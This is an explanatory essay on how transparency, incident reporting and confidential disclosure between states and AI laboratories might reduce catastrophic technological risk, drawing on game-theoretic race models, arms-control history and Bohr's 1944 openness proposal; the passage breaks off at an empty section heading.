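# Transparency and information sharing among states as a tool against catastrophic technological risk

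## What states can tell each other, and why it might make technology safer

A state that runs nuclear reactors, studies dangerous viruses or trains advanced artificial intelligence (AI) learns things that other states would like to know: what has gone wrong, what nearly went wrong, how to prevent it, and how far the work has progressed. Governments have argued since the 1940s about how much of this to share, because sharing can help a neighbour avoid a disaster but can also help a rival catch up.

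*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that after an accident at the Leningrad nuclear plant in 1975, the Soviet organisations that ran reactors of that type did not pass on what they knew. Staff at Chernobyl, where a reactor of the same type exploded in 1986, were unaware of what had caused the earlier accident. The review also describes far-reaching changes that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States and were meant to make a repeat less likely. But the agency's director general wrote in the foreword that the Soviet Union had not acted on the American lessons either, so hearing about an accident is not enough. The failure to communicate after Leningrad also happened within a single country, and rival states have more reasons to keep quiet.

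Transparency means making a state's activities, capabilities or accidents visible to other states, by reporting them or letting others look. Information sharing is narrower: a state passes specific information to chosen recipients, in public or in confidence. An incident notification is a prompt message that something dangerous has happened or may be happening, and a notification threshold is the rule for when to send one. Many disputes about thresholds concern near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Confidence-building measures are agreed exchanges of information or contacts, meant to reduce suspicion and usually made without inspections or penalties. Verification, which means independently checking that a report is true and complete, is a separate and harder step.

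### Four kinds of information

States can disclose roughly four kinds of information: incidents and near misses, safety methods, research results, and capabilities or plans. Some of these are much more valuable to a rival than others.

A report of an incident or near miss contains little that helps anyone build the technology, but it shows rivals that a programme exists and has a weak point, and sometimes how advanced it is. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders could act on the warning. But as Ding (2026) points out in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, competitors could also learn from it that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws.

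Safety methods are often easier to give away, since a rival's accident may hurt the giver too. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that block unauthorised nuclear detonation. These were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* But some AI safety methods, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, also improve the model's performance, so a government that shared them would be helping its rival build better models.

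Of the kinds of information states can share, research results are the most directly useful to rivals and everyone else. Anyone who reads a paper on training models more efficiently can use the method as well as its author can. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues suggest in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that one such paper, published in 2022 on the Chinchilla scaling laws, may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models.

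Information about capabilities and plans includes the size of an arsenal, the location of a data centre and the date of the next big training run. A rival can't learn how to build anything from these facts, but can use them to decide how hard to compete and, in a war, what to bomb. They are also the most likely to calm exaggerated fears.

Rival states can cooperate on some areas of AI safety with less risk than on others. Bucknall and colleagues assessed several areas by asking whether cooperation would advance the technology everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. They found relatively little risk in shared protocols, because writing down what everybody already knows gives little away, and in research on verification. Joint testing of models looked riskier. For example, testing whether a model could help make a biological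 weapon draws on knowledge that governments guard closely.

### How telling could reduce danger

The simplest argument for sharing information is that a state that sees a danger coming can warn others in time for them to avoid it. This already happens in orbit. Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, told a conference in Sydney in October 2025 that for years NASA had written to the Chinese space agency whenever an American and a Chinese satellite seemed likely to collide, asking the Chinese to hold still while the American satellite moved. Often the Chinese agency didn't answer, and once its satellite moved anyway. The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety* reported that the Chinese agency sent its first such warning the day before Drew spoke.

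A warning is only useful if it arrives before the harm, so the threshold for notification matters. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran ten AI incidents through a set of reporting criteria and compared these with existing law. They found that the European Union's AI Act and California's law on advanced AI mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. In California, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) is reportable only if it results in death, injury or property damage. A threshold can also be too low. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI companies, argues that overly broad definitions produce so many reports that serious ones get overlooked. The companies would leave most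 near misses to voluntary sharing.

Sharing information also lets states learn from each other's accidents, a slower benefit but probably a more important one over decades. In *Chernobyl*, an article on Soviet secrecy, Shlyakhter and Wilson observe that people who hide their accidents from one another can learn only from their own. Suppose ten countries operate the same kind of machine and each has one bad near miss per decade. If they share reports, each country can learn from an average of one near miss a year instead of one a decade. The gain shrinks if the machines differ, and it disappears if nobody studies the reports.

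Another argument is that transparency could reduce the mistaken fear behind what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. State A cannot see what state B is doing, so it prepares for the worst. A's preparations make B less safe, and B cannot tell whether they are defensive, so it prepares in turn. A takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up with more weapons than they wanted, or with a faster and less careful research programme, though neither meant to attack. The result can be a technology race, in which each side gains by being first and can go faster by taking less care. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), even if China is not racing to develop AI now, it may feel compelled to once the belief in a race takes hold.

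Accurate information could break the loop at its first step. This idea was part of the thinking behind the physicist Niels Bohr's wartime proposal for openness about the atomic bomb, and it also underlies the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly unarmed aircraft over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. But it only works if A was overestimating B. If B really is ahead, or really is planning something, the truth will make A speed up, and researchers use formal models of races to work out when each effect is stronger. Staying silent does not guarantee calm either, because a rival who isn't given accurate information will often hear a rumour instead. Ding notes that OpenAI launched an effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

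Finally, sharing information lets outsiders catch mistakes. People who built a system, and whose careers depend on it, are badly placed to find its flaws, and secrecy keeps out others who might find them. The IAEA's advisers thought that independent review would "surely" have exposed the design faults of the Chernobyl reactor. The reviewers could have been Soviet, though, so the example supports independent review more than foreign review in particular. Foreign reviewers do have the advantage that the ministry in charge cannot fire them.

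### What stands in the way

A state that leads in a technology has an obvious reason to say nothing about it. In Ding's mathematical model of two competing laboratories, a laboratory with a dangerous finding wants defenders to act on it but knows that its rival will also hear any warning. Laboratories with the most advanced projects lose the most if the rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. If states behave the same way, they will be least likely to share warnings about the newest dangers.

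Officials who want to talk may not be free to. Classified information is restricted by law to people the government has cleared, and disclosing it is punishable. Drew said "political and legal reasons" were why NASA's contact with the Chinese agency had been reduced to emails and dropboxes. Governments can work around this by disclosing a conclusion and keeping the evidence secret. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a proposal for notifying legislatures about certain military uses of AI, would have governments confirm only that they had carried out an internal review and what it concluded about proportionality. The proposal's weakness is that the duty to notify begins with the government's own finding, so a government can avoid the duty by not making the finding.

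Private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail, according to Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute. A government cannot share what its companies have not told it, and the companies have trade secrets to protect.

Fear of punishment can also discourage states from reporting accidents. Reporting one may bring trade restrictions, compensation claims or embarrassment, which a state avoids by hiding the accident unless somebody finds out. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same fear among companies, which quickly become less willing to share information if they expect penalties, lawsuits or a competitive loss. International aviation rules deal with this by requiring investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. This approach is harder to apply between states in general, because no authority can promise a government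 that its neighbours will not close their borders.

An information hazard is true information that is dangerous if it spreads, for example to someone who can use it to make a weapon. Wasil and colleagues stress that nobody can take back a publication, whereas the holder of a secret can always release it later. That is a good reason to be cautious with a research result, but a much weaker reason to withhold a warning. If a government waits a month to report a leaking reactor, its neighbours lose a month in which they could have responded.

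Other states may also not believe what they are told. A government has every incentive to report that its laboratories are safe and its intentions peaceful, so such a report is weak evidence unless someone checks it. But checking can reveal more than the information being checked. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of inspectors who enter a data centre to confirm how much computing power it holds and also learn what security systems protect it.

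### Secrets about other states

States often keep quiet about what they know of each other, as well as about their own secrets. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing the evidence would help other governments to stop and punish Pakistan, but they did not publish it. *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, sets out to explain this kind of silence.

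Their answer is a "disclosure dilemma". A state that knows of a violation would gain from exposing it, but doing so would also show others how the state found out, and they would adapt. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders used the warning to go back and destroy the graves. Firms face a similar dilemma, because competitors can exploit what a firm reveals about its costs.

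Carnegie and Carson argue that a state cannot just publish its conclusion and leave out the sensitive details, because the details make the claim believable. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to show the European Union its firms' input costs, and outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting the firms or hiding the evidence. Sharing the details only with close allies does not solve the problem either. American officials might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a secret nuclear site, but they would also need votes on the IAEA's board from countries like Ghana and Estonia.

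Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that can keep secrets. A state gives it evidence in confidence, the body's experts check the evidence against other sources, and the body publishes its conclusion but not the evidence. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed such procedures, and the United States then supplied intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. By their count, almost half of international organisations have some process for handling confidential material. The security does not have to be perfect. An official at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but use the systems anyway because almost no one else gets in.

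There is some evidence that this works in the nuclear field. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) found that as the IAEA got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing is the more convincing result, since the number of facilities could have fallen for many reasons. But states choose what to hand over, so those with the best spies can steer the agency towards their enemies and away from their friends.

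The theory also covers only part of the problem. A state with evidence against a rival wants to share it but fears the consequences, so reducing those consequences leads it to share. A state that has had an embarrassing accident of its own may not want to disclose it at all, even with better protection for confidential information.

### Public, confidential and tiered disclosure

A state that decides to disclose must also choose its audience. Public disclosure reaches everyone who might need protection and lets independent experts look for errors, but it exposes the state to all the costs described above. Confidential disclosure goes to chosen recipients, sometimes with limits on what they may do with it. The member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, for example, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and recipients may use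 it only for safety and security. Ding's model suggests that once a confidential channel exists, the more advanced laboratories send some of their warnings through it, and a rival who sees a public warning is then much less likely to speed up in response. However, those outside the channel can neither protect themselves nor check what passes through it.

Tiered disclosure gives different recipients different amounts of detail. The International Monetary Fund sorts its most sensitive banking documents into three levels of secrecy. In its April 2026 warning, Anthropic similarly told the public that the vulnerabilities existed, while the technical details of unpatched flaws went through a separate process for getting them fixed. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) discusses a commitment by AI companies to be open with the public except where that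 would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, and to share the fuller version with trusted actors such as their home governments.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American governments' AI safety institutes should tell their counterparts in other countries. It proposes that they share some categories of information, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case. Case-by-case decisions are a problem in an emergency, because officials may have only hours to make them.

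## When knowing more about a rival makes a race safer or more dangerous

Several researchers have used game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to build mathematical models of when information about a rival makes a technology race safer and when it makes the race more dangerous. Each model specifies a few players, what they can do and what they want. Researchers then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. The models can be used to find which conditions an argument for openness or secrecy depends on, but not to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because nobody has measured most of the quantities involved.

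### Knowing who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, though the model is meant to apply to other technology races too. Each team has some ability to build the technology and decides how much care to take. Taking more care slows a team down. Only the winner's care affects the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone, and the less care it took, the higher that chance. Each team would most like to win safely and would least like a disaster. A safe win by a rival falls in between, and the more the teams dislike each other, the closer they rate it to a disaster.

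A team with capability c and safety level s (between 0 and 1) scores c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for a safe win, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on cutting safety.

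Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting its safety level s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more than losing. But each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning without the cut, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and if that number is above 1, teams choose full safety.

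If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams expect to win and so can be careful, while weak teams take more risks. With two teams, s = c/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1.

If everyone knows everything, only the leader's margin Δ over the runner-up matters. The runner-up can overtake by taking Δ less care than the leader, but it then wins with a more dangerous AI. This stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety falls to Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity, so the leader cuts its safety to that level and no further. At the highest enmity (e = 1), a leader with a margin of 0.1 cuts its safety to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

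The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. In the first row, public knowledge is the most dangerous. When capabilities are private, the winner is careless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is careless whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often. In the second row, private knowledge is the most dangerous. All the teams there have low capabilities, so under private knowledge any winner has been careless. Under public knowledge, enmity is low enough that a modest lead discourages the runner-up from trying to catch up. Armstrong and colleagues state in their summary that danger grows the more teams know, but by their own formulas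 this isn't always true once teams know their own strength.

### How much a small lead is worth

In that model, a team that is ahead by a hair always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up but added luck. Two states choose how much care to take, and each has a performance k equal to its capability minus its safety level. The first state wins with probability

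exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

where exp is the exponential function and m is what they call decisiveness. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the earlier one.

Revealing capabilities now has two opposite effects. Two states may discover that they are far apart, so the race is nearly settled and both can be careful, or that they are close, which leads them to cut corners drastically to get ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. Having no knowledge at all, even of one's own capability, was always at least as safe as private knowledge. But the researchers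 regard having no knowledge as a lower bound on what states know, since a government normally has some idea of how its own programme is going.

The switch happens because the danger has a different source in each case. When capabilities are public, it comes from closely matched rivals competing for a tiny advantage. If luck plays some part in who wins, a tiny advantage helps very little, so both sides quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak states that gamble because they suspect they are behind, and a little luck barely changes their reasoning.

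Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early on, while nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end, when the remaining steps are clear. That suggests states should be open about their capabilities early and more guarded later. But states may want to do the opposite, since they are least interested in a rival's progress when the technology is still speculative.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' main historical example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United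 States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead. Either the information came too late to stop programmes already under way, or fear of being behind was never the main reason for them.

Their example of helpful secrecy is South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons without announcing it and did not set off a race, but its neighbours had little means of building a bomb in any case. Examples like these show that the model's mechanisms are possible, but the examples are too few and too open to other explanations to test the model.

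### Trading one technology for another

States in these two models can only compete. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) asked whether states could instead make a deal in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard, in return, gives up the race for the most dangerous kind.

Their model has two states and no fixed end. In each period, a state can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research brings a discovery with probability ν and a failure with probability φ, and a failure by either state lowers both states' payoffs by λ. Each new discovery by the front-runner has a chance θ of being the breakthrough that ends the race, after which the winner gains τ per period and the loser loses κ. An ordinary discovery is worth α per period to a state if only that state has it, and α/2 to each state if both have it.

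Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to acting without one, which may mean an all-out race. The leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough first, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, and both avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused.

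Whether the pact holds depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes without receiving anything. If they are worth more and the stakes of the breakthrough are high, the pact may hold only for medium gaps. A laggard that is too close would rather try to win, and a leader that is too far ahead has no reason to give the laggard anything. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, with α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4, the pact holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard would break it at a gap of one, and the leader would break it at a gap of three or more.

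Lowering the loser's cost κ from 4 to 1 makes the pact fail at every gap between leader and laggard. Higher stakes can therefore make agreement easier, because a leader with more to lose will keep sharing with a laggard that is further behind. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the pact fails whatever the gap.

If the leader pays the laggard money to stay out of the race, the gap between them keeps growing, and eventually the laggard is too far behind to be worth paying. The laggard can see this coming and has a reason to start racing before it happens. Sharing technology avoids this problem because the laggard never loses its ability to go back to racing. In some cases, however, only money works.

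Stafford and Trager found that the pact can sometimes survive without verification. A laggard that can do research in secret may still prefer not to if the breakthrough is far off, or if failures are likely and costly, since a failure would also reveal the secret research. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can instead share discoveries one at a time on a fixed schedule. Such a deal can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has found nothing for a while may run out of discoveries to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

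Their real-world case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and received a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. The promise was added after countries without nuclear weapons objected to an American and Soviet draft that offered them nothing in return. At least one scholar, Swango, disputes that the treaty was such a bargain. There is evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help became more likely to seek weapons, although joining the treaty made them less likely to. Sharing ordinary technology is risky when it is a step towards the dangerous kind, as with AI in the model, where the breakthrough comes from accumulating ordinary discoveries.

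### Inspections that reveal too much

States seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though such limits could save both sides a great deal of money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. A state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspectors who can catch cheating can also learn things that would help the rival in a war.

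In their model, state B may build new weapons and state A wants to stop it. A can offer B a better share of whatever they are disputing, or it can take costly action, such as war or building weapons of its own. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to arm in secret. Let τ be the probability that A detects arming in a given period. B will keep to a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

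The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the advantage G that new weapons would bring, times the chance λ that the effort succeeds, minus the effort's cost k. The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. S is the value the deal creates for both sides together, which is the most A could offer B for complying. B loses it if the weapons succeed and become visible, or if monitoring catches the attempt first. The discount factor δ makes later gains and losses count for less.

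This sets a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because the more A sees, the better it would do in a war, and beyond some point it would rather attack than keep the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, there would be no maximum, and the two sides could always make a deal, however strong B's temptation to cheat. So in this model the obstacle to arms control is the other secrets that inspectors would come across, not mistrust alone.

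Coe and Vaynman found this problem in three very different periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count in the shipyards. They could not agree on limits on armies and aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen.

In the 1990s, the Iraqi office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes was also responsible for his safety. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Saddam had suspended the programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections of sensitive sites, which American officials took as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Inspections did put him in danger, so the case supports the theory. But in the model, both sides know how much inspections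 would expose. The Americans largely failed to see this danger to Saddam, and their mistake helped cause the 2003 war.

States can sometimes soften this trade-off. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. In the second round it proposed inspecting a single missile factory, using a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had come to think that their generals were mainly protecting their own incompetence. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by a change of leaders or social unrest in rival states can also make arms control possible.

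Under the model, the easiest thing to monitor should be a physical object that is large, slow to build and far from other secrets. Coe and Vaynman cite cyber weapons as an example of arms that are much harder to limit than warships. AI software seems to have the same disadvantages.

### Warnings that hint at progress

A state's own reports, like inspections, can reveal more than it intended. Ding illustrates this with a model of two rival AI laboratories, one of which must decide whether to warn defenders about a dangerous finding.

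A rival that sees the laboratory's warning learns that the laboratory may well be advanced, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. The rival can infer this even though the warning includes no technical details and no measure of how good the laboratory's models are. It then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates.

In one example, 60% of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced (q = 0.6). The rival gains by accelerating if the chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory is above 40% (u = 0.4). If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 2 (K_H = 2) and a less advanced one loses 1 (K_L = 1). Reporting brings a benefit b and a burden that varies randomly between 0 and 5 (C = 5). A laboratory reports if its burden is below b − Kx, where K is its loss if the rival accelerates and x is the probability that the rival accelerates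 after a warning.

Suppose b is 1. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would report equally often, 60% of warnings would come from advanced ones, and accelerating would pay. If the rival accelerated after three-quarters of warnings, advanced laboratories would stop reporting, since they would expect to lose 1.5 to gain 1. Less advanced ones would expect to lose only 0.75, so those with low reporting costs would carry on. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, and accelerating would not pay. The equilibrium lies in between, where exactly 40% of warnings come from advanced laboratories and the rival is indifferent. Ding shows that this happens at x = b/b†, where

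b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2 = 2.8

So the rival accelerates after 1/2.8, or about 36%, of warnings. If a government doubles the benefit of reporting to 2, for instance by paying a subsidy, the figure rises to about 71%. The last column of the table shows the second case with a confidential channel added.

| | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 2, with confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
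| Advanced laboratories that report | 5.7% | 11.4% | 36.0% |
| Less advanced laboratories that report | 12.9% | 25.7% | 38.0% |
| All dangerous findings reported | 8.6% | 17.1% | 36.8% |
| Chance of acceleration after a public warning | 36% | 71% | 10% |
| Dangerous findings followed by acceleration | 3.1% | 12.2% | 2.5% |

The subsidy doubles the number of warnings and makes each one twice as likely to provoke the rival, so it quadruples the amount of acceleration. An official who looked only at the warnings would miss this, because they would see more warnings with the same 40% share coming from advanced laboratories.

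Whether the extra warnings are worth it depends on how much each one reduces the risk of an accident. In Ding's numerical illustration, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and acceleration raises it by 4. With those values, the average warning in the example lowers the risk by 1.6 points when b is 1, but by only 0.14 points when b is 2. The subsidy would double the number of warnings but cut their total benefit by more than 80%.

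In the table, a confidential report, which the rival never sees, brings a benefit of 1.8 instead of 2 because it reaches fewer defenders. An advanced laboratory will go public only if the extra 0.2 makes up for the expected loss from acceleration, 2x. So x can't stay above 10%, because if it did, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially and the rival would have no reason to react to public warnings. More than twice as many findings now get reported, and acceleration falls by about four-fifths.

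This result depends on the rival being unable to see the channel. When states warn each other, the rival is often the one that needs the warning, so excluding it would defeat the purpose. The result supports confidential reporting to allies, or to an international body that can keep secrets, much more than direct lines between rivals.

Warnings that nobody subsidises lower the overall risk of accidents if a laboratory's only gain from issuing one is a smaller chance of an accident that would also hurt it. This holds even though some warnings provoke the rival to accelerate. Because reporting takes resources and may shrink its lead, the laboratory will issue a warning only if it expects defenders to reduce the risk by more than the rival's acceleration increases it. Lower overall risk is no longer guaranteed if the laboratory has other reasons to publish, such as good publicity, or if the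 warning protects its own users while the acceleration endangers other people.

Compulsory publication removes this test and the rival's reason to discount warnings. In the example, 60% of the warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would always accelerate. With Ding's accident figures, each published finding would add one percentage point to the risk. If defenders could cut the risk by 5 points instead of 3, compulsory publication would do more good than voluntary warnings. A duty to report publicly is therefore easiest to justify where others can use the warning to reduce the risk substantially.

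### Why the models disagree

Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues disagree mainly about how much luck affects who wins. Close rivals who can see each other will cut almost every corner if the better performer always wins, but not if the outcome is uncertain. Knowledge looks more dangerous in both models than in Stafford and Trager's because it can only change how hard states compete. In Stafford and Trager's model, states that know the size of the gap between them can strike a bargain over it. Coe and Vaynman add the possibility of attack, so in their model information can be harmful even when neither side is racing to develop anything new.

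The models also give different results on whether a close race is dangerous. In the first two it is, at least when small leads matter. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In its model, states learn over time how to get the same performance at less risk. If enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning with what it has, it may use a technology it barely understands. Once it catches up, it can compete just as well with a version it understands better. The first two models have no such learning, so a state can be safer only by accepting worse performance.

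In most of these models, whatever a state learns about its rival's capabilities is true, so the models leave out false claims like Khrushchev's boasts. Each state also acts as a single person would, with no companies or agencies that withhold information from the government. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, information about capabilities comes from outside, and nobody decides whether to share it.

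The models' most important limitation for this subject is their assumption that the players already know how dangerous the technology is. One of the main arguments for sharing accident reports is that states do not know this and could learn it from each other. Only Ding's model includes part of this learning effect. In that model, confirmation of a danger makes accelerating less attractive to the rival, and the rival speeds up only if the hint of progress outweighs this deterrent. When q is no higher than u, the rival never accelerates. A report about a leak at an old reactor or a fault in a widely used system reveals almost nothing about who is ahead, so by this reasoning a state can share it without provoking anyone.

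### Sharing safety methods

These results mostly concern revealing capabilities or progress, and they don't carry over directly to safety methods. Sharing a method for preventing accidents need not reveal how far ahead anyone is, but a rival that feels safer may take more risks. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

In the model, each state can use the most powerful version of a technology it has, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. In one example with fairly low enmity, if the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they use only the weaker version. If the chance is below about 17%, both use the most powerful version at once. A shared safety method that cut the risk from 21% to just under 17% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. A much better method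 would make a disaster less likely, because once both states are using the most powerful version, making it safer can't lead them to take more risks.

When enmity is higher, states are already willing to use riskier versions of a technology, so a safety improvement is less likely to tempt them into using something new and more likely to simply make them safer. Unfortunately, bitter rivals are also the least inclined to help each other. This result suggests that the United States was right to explain permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons, to the Soviet Union. Both countries had already deployed nuclear weapons, so better locks could hardly have persuaded either to start.

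When states are still holding back from a technology, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might wait to share a safety method until it removes most of the risk. Researchers could also work on making a weaker version of the technology safer, so that states choose it over the powerful one. Their advice doesn't resolve one problem with waiting. If a state is already using the dangerous version in secret, it goes without the safety method in the meantime, and nobody outside knows that the state needs it.

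## The atomic secret and the proposal for openness, 1944 to 1958

In 1944 the United States and Britain were secretly building an atomic bomb, and they had to decide what to tell the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had joined the project after escaping from occupied Denmark, wanted them to raise the subject with Moscow before the bomb was ready.

### Bohr's argument

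Bohr made his case in memoranda of July 1944 and March 1945, and later quoted long passages from both in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). He thought the American lead would be short because the project had turned out smaller than expected and its scientists kept finding easier ways to produce the explosive material. Before long, any country with enough industry might be able to produce it too. The American lead, however large, could then turn into a permanent danger for everyone.

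Secret preparations would feed the security dilemma and start an arms race. Bohr thought only openness about science, industry and even military preparations could prevent it. No government would normally accept this, so every country would need a guarantee of security in return. He believed inspectors with a right of entry could check compliance, because the plants that made bomb material were so unusual. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction that production would become simpler. Production did become simpler, and a modern centrifuge plant for enriching uranium is far easier to hide than the huge wartime factories.

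Bohr proposed that the allies begin by asking each other how they would respond if the possibilities that physicists had discussed openly before the war came true. They could do this without handing over any designs or stopping work on the bomb. The answers would be useful in themselves, since the allies could judge each other's sincerity only by asking what each would concede. But the offer had to come early, because once one side had the bomb, or was close to it, the same proposal would look like an attempt at coercion.

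### How Churchill and Roosevelt responded

According to Aaserud's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, Bohr's meeting with Winston Churchill on 16 May 1944 was a disaster. The president of the Royal Society had feared that the prime minister would not be able to follow Bohr's "inarticulate whisper". Churchill, who was busy preparing the Normandy landings, hardly let Bohr explain himself. Franklin Roosevelt was much more encouraging in August and promised to raise the idea with Churchill.

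Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's proposal when they met at Hyde Park in September. Their agreement, published as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), turned down a suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the atomic project, which the British code-named Tube Alloys. It also called for enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill wrote to his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". One reason for the suspicion was a letter from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa inviting Bohr to Moscow, although Bohr had written his polite refusal together with the British secret service.

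In a 1964 lecture, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, explained that Churchill and Roosevelt had rejected a proposal Bohr never made (*J. Robert Oppenheimer*, edited by Meade, 2023). Under Bohr's plan, someone with Roosevelt's authority would talk to Stalin, and the world would hear about the bomb only after the governments had reached an agreement.

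Roosevelt's own advisers were no better informed. Three days after the Hyde Park agreement, the president discussed Bohr with Cherwell and Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) summarises Bohr's ideas as immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany and a peace that Britain and America would maintain by controlling the bomb, which was almost the opposite of what Bohr wanted. Bush worried that too close a partnership with Britain would harm relations with Russia, but he did not say so because Cherwell was in the room. He also complained that Roosevelt had discussed post-war policy with the British without first consulting the secretary of war. Because secrecy had limited the discussion to so few people, the president decided the matter without hearing the best arguments from either side.

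In July 1945, after the first successful test, President Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon. He did not say it was atomic or suggest talks about controlling it.

### Why inspectors would not be enough

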